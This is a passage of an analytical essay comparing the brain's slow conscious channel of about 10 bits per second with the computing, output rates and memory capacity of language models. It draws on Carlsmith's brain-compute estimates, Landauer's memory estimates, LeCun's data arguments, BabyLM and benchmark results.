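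Shieber claims that Block's machine is no counterexample if we assume that the machine has to fit into the universe. He doesn't claim to have proved that whatever passes the test is intelligent.

Aaronson instead uses the table to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that human minds can do things no computer could ever do. Aaronson points out that people judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a finite amount of information, for which he allows a generous 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could list the right response to every such exchange, so a program that passes the test must exist in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks no computer could pass must therefore argue about resources, for example by claiming that every successful program would need to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table does. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this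 claim, and little hope of proving it with present mathematics even if it is true.

Aaronson also describes a reply that several writers have made to John Searle, a philosopher who held that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. They argue that if a compact, efficient program passes, the only explanation is that it represents abstract concepts and has some ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to say whether a compact program would be conscious and a table would not. The question of ability does not depend on the answer. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons) and one table entry in each would run out of entries after five seconds of conversation. People talk for hours, so they must be composing most of what they say from a far smaller store than a table of such conversations would need.

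The size limits therefore mean that pure memorisation can't explain what lies behind the slow channel, but they don't show what kind of computing is needed instead, or how much.

### How much the brain computes

Computing is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and computer speed is measured in FLOP per second. Brains don't do arithmetic this way, but we can still ask how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform the same tasks. Joseph Carlsmith tried to answer this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He consulted more than 30 experts, including Meister and Zador.

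His main method starts from the spikes that neurons send each other. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this by adding one number to a running total, so each arrival takes one FLOP.

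Real synapses are more complicated. For instance, their effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and one published model uses 40 FLOP to compute that alone. A full count also has to include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires and the changes that make up learning. Carlsmith thinks 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would plausibly cover everything that matters, and that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough.

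Other methods weakly support numbers of this size. Neurons can't spike much more often than Carlsmith assumes, because at 1.8 spikes per second per neuron the brain would use more energy than it normally does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the work of the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Physics also sets an upper limit, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

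These are estimates of how much computing would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, but a cleverer design might need fewer. He also assumes that the computer has adequate memory but not an absurd amount, which excludes designs such as a giant lookup table. Such a table performs almost no arithmetic, so its FLOP count would be tiny however much memory it used.

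Dividing Carlsmith's figures by 10 bits per second gives the computing behind each bit of deliberate behaviour:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 10 bits/s = 10¹⁴ FLOP per bit

Estimates of the brain's computing range from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ FLOP per bit. They count all the brain's activity toward the ten bits per second, including balance, breathing and the parts of vision that a typist doesn't need, so a deliberate bit probably takes less computing.

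### The cost of a bit in a language model

The same calculation is possible for a language model if its maker publishes the size of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is no longer among the strongest models, but its figures are public. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or word fragment). Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

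2 × 37 × 10⁹ = 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

A token of English has four to five characters. At one bit per character, as for the typist, it carries 4 to 5 bits, slightly more than the 3.7 bits that Zhong and colleagues measured on stories. Taking 4.5 bits as the middle value:

7.4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 4.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per bit

This is about 6,000 times less than the central figure for the brain and 60 times less than the lowest. Simpler tasks can take even less computing per bit. Carlsmith mentions that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture. If it chooses among 1,000 categories, as in the standard test for such networks, its answer carries at most 10 bits, so it uses at least about 10⁹ FLOP per bit.

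Many newer models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more computing for each answer. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, does this with a network of the same size as V3. Suppose it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning that the user never sees, followed by an answer of 100 tokens. Only the answer counts as output, and it carries 450 bits. The computing covers all 10,100 tokens:

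10,100 × 7.4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 450 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP per bit

The computation per bit is now a hundred times higher, just inside the range for the brain. If the answer is a plain yes or no, it carries at most one bit, so the computation rises to at least 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per bit, above the brain's central figure.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the model has caught up with the brain, because people also think before they answer. The 10 bits per second in the calculation for the brain apply to someone who is typing or talking all the time. A person who thinks for ten minutes and then writes 450 bits at full speed takes 645 seconds, and her brain's cost per bit is much higher than the typist's:

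| Case | Computing (FLOP) | Output (bits) | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing for 45 seconds | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ | 450 | 10¹⁴ |
| Person thinking for ten minutes, then typing | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | 450 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Model answering at once | 7.4 × 10¹² | 450 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Model answering after 10,000 hidden tokens | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | 450 | 1.7 × 10¹² |

The rows for the person use Carlsmith's central figure, which could be a hundred times too high or too low. When the person and the model are both thinking, the brain still uses several hundred times as much computing per bit as the model.

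The figures for the model depend on several simplifications. Two FLOP per parameter leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows as the text gets longer. It also leaves out reading the question, and a model that reads a long document before writing one sentence may do most of its computing while reading. The 4.5 bits per token apply to ordinary English prose. If a model writes more predictably, each token carries less information and each bit takes more computing. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times as much computing per token, so the leading models, whose makers mostly keep their size secret, could be much closer to the brain in computing per bit.

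The estimate of computing per bit also leaves out training. By a common rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about a hundred years to do that much computing. How much training adds to each bit depends on how many answers the model gives before its owner retires it.

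The comparison shows that the computing behind each bit differs by a factor of a million between an image classifier and a person who pauses to think, and can differ a hundredfold between answers from a single language model. Even with perfect figures, it couldn't show that the model thinks more efficiently than a person, because it counts 450 bits of a routine letter the same as 450 bits of a new proof. It also couldn't show that the brain wastes its neurons, because Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to imitate what they do, without establishing whether all that activity is necessary.

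### Whether faster output brings ability

If computing and throughput are separate, a machine's capability and output speed could each improve without the other. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could run on a single graphics chip and write faster than any typist, but its stories and arguments tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs.

Reasoning models even give up speed for accuracy. At 100 tokens per second, a model that answers at once has a throughput of 450 bits per second, 45 times the typist's. If it first writes 10,000 hidden tokens, the same answer takes 101 seconds:

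450 bits ÷ 101 s ≈ 4.5 bits/s

That is just below the range of the human slow channel, and people use models in this way for the hardest problems.

Speed does matter when the situation changes during the decision. A driver who has to choose among four equally likely responses must process 2 bits. At the 5 bits per second that Hyman measured, this takes 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres. A machine that made the same choice at a kilobit per second would need 2 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about 6 centimetres. The machine's speed would be an advantage only if it chose the right response.

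Zheng and Meister mention StarCraft matches in which programs may act no faster than people. These matches test how much a program's skill depends on speed. Without the limit, a program could steer dozens of units separately during a battle. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) reported that DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players while limited to 22 actions every five seconds.

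Each of AlphaStar's actions could count as up to three on the game's counter, so the limit allowed about 13 counted actions per second. Zheng and Meister assume 1 bit per action for professionals, which would put AlphaStar's limit at about 13 bits per second, compared with their estimate of 16.7 for the fastest human players. AlphaStar therefore played better than nearly everyone at about the human rate. The organisers limited only its actions, so it could use as much computing for each choice as its hardware allowed. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since a program doesn't misclick or tire, and more of its actions may have been useful.

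### The forecast from computing power

Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every task that humans now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Machines could come to excel at all these tasks even if that reason is wrong.

Computing power alone was clearly not enough in 2020. Carlsmith notes that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, more than the top of his range for the brain. Yet nobody had a program that would have made Fugaku as capable as a person, and he stresses that such software may be very hard to create. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Any modern computer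 is fast enough to simulate 302 simple model neurons, so the obstacle was a lack of knowledge about how the real ones work.

The mathematician Gil Kalai raised with Aaronson the related possibility that an efficient program for human conversation exists but would take an exponential amount of computing to find. In that case, progress toward finding it would be very slow even if computing power doubled every two years.

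Results from 2026 make this look too pessimistic, at least for tasks on a screen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all of the games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and is the one it treats as comparable across models.

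This kind of score doesn't measure how fast a model produced its moves, so it can't directly show whether Astra was faster than its predecessors. But speed is unlikely to explain Astra's score, because the games wait for the player's next move and there is no benefit to moving sooner. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, 37 percentage points higher, with a different harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its context. That gain came from better handling of information between moves.

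Mathematics is an even clearer case, because the length of the output hardly changes. The problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, usually have a number or another short expression as their answer. A ten-digit number is 33 bits, which a person could type in about three seconds. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problems and removed some between those dates, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but correct answers did not require more bits.

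Neither rise fits a doubling of computing power every two years, which would mean growth of 19 per cent in six months and 50 per cent in fourteen. Companies also bought many more chips, trained their models differently and let them reason for longer, and we can't tell from the scores how much each of these contributed. More computing for each answer probably helped, which would support the idea that ability depends on computing. But Zheng and Meister's word "simply" leaves out software, which need not improve on a regular schedule.

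The forecast has held up better than the reason given for it, but it refers to "every task", which covers far more than games and mathematics. Neither test involves cooking, nursing or repairing a roof, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached general intelligence.

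## How much a person learns at ten bits per second

If everything a person learns has to pass through the ten-bits-per-second channel, she can learn at most a few gigabytes in her lifetime. That is far less than her brain seems able to store or her eyes take in. Anyone building a human-level machine could use this figure to estimate how much the machine has to store, but the figure is correct only if people learn little without noticing.

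### A lifetime in gigabytes

Zheng and Meister imagine a person who absorbs 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years and never forgets anything. A century has about 3.15 × 10⁹ seconds:

10 bits/s × 3.15 × 10⁹ s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ bits

That is just under 4 gigabytes (GB), or 4 billion bytes. Zheng and Meister describe this rate as the pace of a Speed Cards champion, although at the record of 17.7 bits per second the total would be 7 GB. People sleep, forget and spend much of the day on things they already know, so they must retain much less.

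People also inherit information through their genome, which has about 3 billion bases, the letters of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome carries at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 GB. This limit is generous because it assumes that every base shapes the brain independently, while only a small fraction of bases belong to genes, and not all genes are active in the brain. Together, the genome and experience supply at most about 5 GB.

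The brain appears to have room for far more. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and each can store an estimated 5 bits in its strength. That makes 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which Zheng and Meister give as about 50 terabytes (50,000 GB). This apparent capacity is about 10,000 times what a person could ever need to store.

Genes can't set synapses one by one, because the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits spread over 10¹⁴ synapses come to only 0.00006 bits each. Genes have to supply rules instead, such as which types of cell connect to each other. The retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a change in a single gene can alter the connections of one type in thousands of places.

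Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has room to store things wastefully, with many copies or with simple learning rules that living cells can carry out. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, infers from the same figures that the brain must interleave many memories in the same cells. That doesn't follow, because a large store can hold a small amount of information without memories sharing space. His doubts about the 50 TB figure are more important. He lists evidence against synapses holding long-term memories at all. For example, most of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses in the hippocampus last only about two weeks, while memories can last a lifetime. If he is right, counting synapses doesn't measure the brain's long-term storage.

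### What people retain

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much information people store, based on what they remember. He used measured rates of learning and forgetting, and separately considered how much information people need for the things they do from memory. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes (MB).

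*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer measured the rate of learning. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took tests, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help. People who had never seen or heard the material often took the same tests, which showed how many answers people could get right by guessing.

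Suppose guessers get half of the true/false questions right and people who saw the material get nine in ten. A guesser has 1 bit of uncertainty about each answer. Someone who is right nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, the same as for the biased coin, so she has retained about half a bit per question. Landauer divided such amounts by the time people had spent studying and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

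Sixteen waking hours a day for 70 years is about 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds, in which a person would take in 3 × 10⁹ bits at 2 bits per second. Forgetting reduces this further. Landauer's estimate is about 30 times lower than Zheng and Meister's, but most of the difference comes from their assumptions about sleep, lifespan and perfect attention, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

The method is biased towards low estimates because a test reveals only the memories its questions ask about. Someone who recognises a photograph of a street may also remember the colour of a door that no question mentioned. Merkle points out a larger gap, which is that Landauer didn't measure what people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle.

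Landauer also suggested that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more capacity than it needs to store them, but this remains a guess.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun uses similar arithmetic to reach a very different number. LeCun (2024), in slides for a talk at Harvard, starts from a child of four, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He assumes 2 million optic nerve fibres for the two eyes, carrying 10 bytes per second each:

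16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

His figure of under 12 bytes per second for language fits the slides' assumptions of 250 words a minute and 2 bytes per token, with each token about three-quarters of a word. A language model of the time was trained on 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text, yet the child has received about 50 times more data through her eyes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he concludes that people get most of their knowledge from observing and interacting with the world, and little from language.

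LeCun has since lowered the figure for the eyes. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports a newer version in which each fibre carries about 1 byte per second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes. This agrees much better with the guinea pig recordings, which imply about 10 bits per second per fibre. Training sets have also grown, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives 10¹⁴ bytes for all the text on the internet. The child's total was fifty times larger in the earlier comparison, but the two are now roughly equal. The child's total is also slightly overstated, because her two eyes see nearly the same scene.

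LeCun counts data that arrives, while Landauer counts information that stays:

| Quantity | What it counts | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Vision by age four, LeCun's figure of 2024 | received | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Vision by age four, LeCun's later figure | received | about 10¹⁴ |
| 100 years at 10 bits per second | upper limit on what a person retains through the slow channel | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Landauer's estimate for an adult | retained | about 10⁸ |

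Both kinds of number can be right. A security camera that films an empty corridor for a year produces an enormous amount of data, but one sentence can describe everything that happened. In the interview, Fridman objects that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may teach more than a byte of video. LeCun replies that language only approximates a much richer world, and that tasks such as building something from wood depend on mental models that have little to do with words. His reply gives a reason to value experience, but the number of bytes doesn't strengthen that reason.

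People born blind are a difficult case for the argument from volume, because they receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes and still develop general intelligence. Xie and Alanwar report that what blind people learn through language about how animals look mostly agrees with what sighted people know, with colour as the main exception. Blind people do have touch and hearing, so LeCun could still be right that some experience of the world is necessary, but the amount needed must be far less than the eyes deliver.

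### Learning without noticing

Zheng and Meister's total leaves out anything that people might learn unconsciously from the images that cross their retinas all day. They argue that this is very little, and their main example is a set of experiments in which researchers raised kittens among vertical black and white stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side. In an ordinary environment they would have seen lines at all angles. Their visual cortex partly reorganised itself in response. If it fully absorbed the change, Zheng and Meister calculate, the kittens learned:

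log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

This is the information needed to pick one 40-degree range out of the four or five that fit into 180 degrees. Specifying both ends of the range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits, which is still almost nothing to learn from weeks of continuous seeing. The number stays small because the mix of angles is about the same everywhere in the image, so the visual cortex doesn't have to learn the range separately for every point. The mixes of colours and of coarse and fine detail are also about the same everywhere.

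The example is fair for what it covers, but the overall mix of angles is about the simplest thing a person can learn by looking. People also learn how cloth folds, how a friend walks and how hard to brake on a wet road. These regularities involve many features at once, and nobody has counted the bits in them. A skilled potter can't put into words most of what she has learned about shaping clay by hand, so Landauer's kind of test would miss it too.

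The lifetime total would be much too low if the brain stored even a small fraction of the sensory information that bypasses the ten-bit channel. If it kept 0.01 per cent of the 10 million bits per second that the optic nerve carries, unconscious learning would add 1,000 bits per second, a hundred times what Zheng and Meister allow. To fill synapses with a capacity of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in a century, a person would have to retain about 160,000 bits per second, which is 16,000 times the rate of the slow channel but less than 2 per cent of the optic nerve's.

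"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" acknowledges that learning might bypass the ten-bits-per-second channel, but says nobody has made a convincing proposal for how. Research on machines has since produced a candidate.

### Learning from a child's camera

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a neural network on 868 hours of video from cameras that 34 young children wore on their heads. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches of a second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. It can copy the look of things from the first frame, so its main task is to work out how they have moved. Nobody labels the video or tells the network what to pay attention to.

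After training, the researchers got answers from the network by slightly changing its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shifted one patch of the cup and checked which other pixels the network predicted would move with it. To judge depth, they gave it the views from two eyes and measured how far each point shifted between them. The network picked the more distant of two points over 90 per cent of the time. It followed motion and outlined objects almost as well as several systems that had learned from human-labelled examples.

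A second network did about as well on most tasks after training on 132 hours of video from one child, less than 1 per cent of LeCun's 16,000 hours. It still did about as well when it was trained on the video only once, in order of the child's age. So video does teach a great deal about the physical world, as LeCun says, but learning these skills takes only a small part of what a child sees.

The design of the learner matters at least as much as the amount of data. V-JEPA 2, a video model from June 2025 that follows LeCun's approach, learned from internet-scale video and a small amount of robot data, according to the abstract that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes. It scored nearly perfectly on Aw and colleagues' test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes its support. When Aw and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the children's video, it did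 clearly worse than their own network.

Their success also counts against LeCun's claim to Fridman that training networks to reconstruct the missing parts of images had been "essentially a complete failure" as a way of learning useful representations. But the network does have a weakness he describes, which is that it predicts a blurry average when several futures are possible.

Aw and colleagues did not test whether the network knows that a hidden object still exists, or whether it can name anything. They compared it with other programs rather than with children. They also wrote the procedures for extracting answers themselves. They suggest that evolution might have provided similar procedures as brain circuits, and that these are simple enough to fit into the genome.

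The network's way of learning matters for Zheng and Meister's premise because every patch it predicts wrongly can adjust it, without a slow stage selecting the patch first. This shows that a learner can pick up useful skills from a stream of images without deliberate attention, but not that brains learn this way or how many bits such skills take.

A child can also decide where to look and what to pick up, which the network can't. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) consider human-like learning still out of reach for AI models. They propose a system that learns by both observing and acting, and switches between the two according to signals it generates itself. A slow channel could contribute a lot to learning in such a system, because the few bits that turn the head determine which millions of bits arrive next.

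### A child's share of language

Machines learn language from far more data than people do. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has encountered between 30 and 400 million words by the age of 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model trains on. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is 28,000 times Xie and Alanwar's upper figure of 400 million.

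At the 5 bits per word used for the typist, 400 million words carry 2 × 10⁹ bits, or 250 MB. This is an upper limit on what anyone could learn from the words themselves, and it is close to Landauer's estimate of the total amount an adult remembers.

Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good language models on an amount of text closer to the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round, with new data in Dutch and Chinese as well as English. One track has a limit of 100 million words and another has a limit of 10 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) says the organisers want both cheaper training methods and models that researchers can use to study how people learn language.

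The leading entries learn more from each sentence by changing how the model is trained. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the system that won the 2025 language-task ranking for models trained on 10 million words. It learns by guessing hidden words and adjusts which words to hide as training goes on. Other strong entries combined guessing hidden words with predicting the next one.

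These models show that a machine can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the contest focuses on narrow tests, such as whether a model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than a similar ungrammatical one. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), tests for models that learn from children's recordings tend to be small, to cover little of the language and to use words that the recordings don't contain.

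The contest's rules also allow ten passes through the text and unlimited computing. This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because a model can partly make up for scarce data by doing more computing on each sentence, and brains may do the same. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives a person listening to 160 words a minute nearly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each word. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per word, less than a thousandth as much. The comparison is crude, since much of the brain's computing goes to other things, but people may need so little data partly because their brains do so much computing.

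Inheritance could account for another part, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. The genome limits this head start to 0.8 GB, but a small amount of information can greatly reduce the data a learner needs if it specifies the right structure. For example, the way Aw and colleagues divided their video frames takes only a few lines to describe, and dividing them differently made the network substantially worse.

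### Five gigabytes in parameters

To compare the 5 GB with a language model, one needs to know how much a model can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with random strings, which contain no patterns to learn and leave memorising as the only option. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. A token therefore carried 11 bits and a string 704. The amount a model had memorised was:

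memorised bits = H(x) − H(x | model)

H(x) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the strings, and H(x | model) is that length when the description can use the trained model's predictions. The memorised amount rose with the number of strings until it reached a ceiling. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

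*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, gives a lower figure of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts that the models met 1,000 times each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of roughly 2 to 4. They convert the estimates for people as follows:

| Estimate | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
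| Landauer's estimate for an adult | 10⁹ | 280 million | 500 million |
| Zheng and Meister's 5 GB | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 11 billion | 20 billion |
| All synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 140 trillion | 250 trillion |

If 5 GB is the right limit, storage is no obstacle to human-level machine intelligence. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, could hold about 300 GB, or 60 times as much. If people retain a lot through unconscious learning, the necessary size could be anywhere between the last two rows. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of at most 20 million parameters, so their ratio may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

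Even with an exact conversion, we could infer little about ability. A model full of random strings has used its entire capacity and can only recite them. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example, a model asked for 2¹⁰⁰. The answer has 31 digits, and memorising it takes about 100 bits, but a model that can multiply doesn't need to store it. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, and only then began to rely on general patterns and to predict new text better.

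The same is true of people. A memory champion who memorises the order of a deck of cards acquires 226 bits that are useless as soon as someone shuffles the deck. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. A player who knows them can improve for years by working out their consequences, with hardly any new information from outside.

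## The argument that a slow channel is enough for general intelligence

The sufficiency argument goes from people to machines in four steps:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Their deliberate thought and action pass through the slow channel, at 5 to 50 bits per second.
3. So general intelligence needs no wider channel.
4. A machine can easily have a channel that wide, so bandwidth is no barrier to human-level machine intelligence.

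People have general intelligence by definition here, because they set the standard for human-level machine intelligence. Machines can easily match the human rate. Zheng and Meister mention that people get anxious when their home wireless network drops below 100 megabits per second, which is ten million times the typist's rate. The gap is so large that it hardly matters whether the human rate is 5 or 50 bits per second.

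It is less certain that deliberate thought passes through the slow channel. People's slowness at mental arithmetic suggests that silent reasoning isn't much faster than speech, but nobody has measured its speed directly. Even if thought does pass through the channel, the channel may carry only the results of thinking done elsewhere in the brain. General intelligence might then also need processing with a much higher capacity than the channel itself. The argument is therefore most open to challenge where it infers what general intelligence needs from the channel people have.

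### Turing's teleprinter

Alan Turing relied on a slow channel in 1950, two years before Hick measured one. When he proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wanted typed answers so that no tone of voice could help the judge. He thought the ideal arrangement was a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends each character over a wire, between two rooms. Standard British teleprinters sent 50 signal units per second and needed 7.5 units for a character:

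50 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 6.7 characters/s

At one bit per character, that is about 7 bits per second for English, a little slower than the typist.

Turing's sample conversation is even slower. The judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and gets a six-digit reply after about 30 seconds. Six digits are 20 bits, so the rate is about 0.7 bits per second. The reply is also wrong by 100, perhaps on purpose, because a machine that added instantly and perfectly would be easy to recognise.

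The idea that conversation is enough to reveal intelligence is much older. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2025) quotes René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words when touched but could never give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it.

A judge can recognise intelligence through a teleprinter because she can ask about anything, and each answer has to fit her question. But the wire doesn't supply that intelligence. It would carry the same 7 bits per second from a person, a capable program or, for the first half minute or so, Block's table of stored replies.

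### Writing at a bit per second

The physicist Stephen Hawking lost his voice after an operation in 1985. For years he wrote by pressing a switch to pick words from lists on a screen, and he reported a top speed of 15 words a minute:

15 words/min × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ÷ 60 s/min = 1.25 bits/s

That is an eighth of the typist's rate. Hawking finished *A Brief History of Time* this way and went on publishing physics. By about 2012 he was working the switch with a cheek muscle and managed only one or two words a minute, or roughly 0.1 bits per second.

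The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote even more slowly. After a stroke in 1995, he could move little more than his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. Each word took about two minutes on average, or 0.04 bits per second, which is 1/250 of the typist's rate.

So a machine doesn't need fast output to be intelligent. But these cases can't show that anyone could think at such slow rates. Bauby composed, revised and memorized each passage before the assistant arrived, so he probably thought much faster than he could communicate by blinking. Both men could also still understand speech at the usual rate, and both had decades of learning behind them when they lost their own speech.

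### What the few bits select

The main objection to this argument is that the channel for human thought and speech can be slow because the rest of the system is so large. Ordering from a menu works the same way. A diner who orders number 43 from a menu of 64 dishes conveys only 6 bits, but gets an elaborate meal because the kitchen already has a recipe, ingredients and a cook.

Jiang applies this to conversation. Two speakers share a language, a history, a relationship and a view of the room, so a short sentence only has to point to some of this shared knowledge and update it. Xie and Alanwar call the shared knowledge of a language a codebook, meaning a table of codes that sender and receiver both have. A word is an index into the table, and its content is in the listener's head. A 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, so choosing one of them conveys at most:

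log₂ 42,000 ≈ 15 bits

A speaker who says "car" sends no more than about ten bits, and the listener pictures a box on four wheels. A photograph of a car takes a few million bits.

People can add to the codebook as they talk. In an experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, pairs of people had to identify abstract figures from each other's descriptions. One pair first called a figure "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and after several rounds called it "the ice skater". At one bit per character, the description shrank from 73 bits to 14 because the partners now shared more knowledge about the figure.

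Image compression shows how much more information a receiver can hold than the message it is sent. Xie and Alanwar report a system that needs 0.003 bits per pixel, so a picture of a million pixels takes 3,000 bits, which a typist would take five minutes to enter at ten bits per second. The system sends a caption and a very coarse code for the image, and the receiver fills in the rest with a diffusion model, a network trained on many pictures. A diffusion model with a billion parameters of 2 bytes each occupies 16 billion bits, about five million times as much as the message. Measuring only the message would therefore greatly underestimate what it takes to produce the picture.

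Understanding speech also depends on stored codes. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater described a "Now-or-Never bottleneck" in 2016. Memory for raw sound fades within a fraction of a second, so a listener has to recode speech as it arrives, turning sounds into words she already knows and those words into larger units of meaning.

An experiment by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) shows how such codes let a person do more through the same channel. A student heard digits at one per second and repeated them. Over 20 months and about 230 hours of practice, the longest list he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes and 49.2 seconds, close to the record for a mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. The digits still arrived at 3.3 bits per second, so practice had given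 him a larger set of codes for numbers rather than a wider channel.

The same holds for physical skills, such as the dancer's learned sequences. Jiang argues that copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another could not transfer a skill like piano playing, because the pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting errors.

Mathematicians use this kind of compression extensively. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, definitions build on earlier definitions. Xie and Alanwar report that definitions stay about the same length however many levels lie beneath them, while their fully expanded length grows exponentially with the number of levels. If each definition used two from the level below, one thirty levels up would expand to about a billion basic definitions.

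### What survives of the argument

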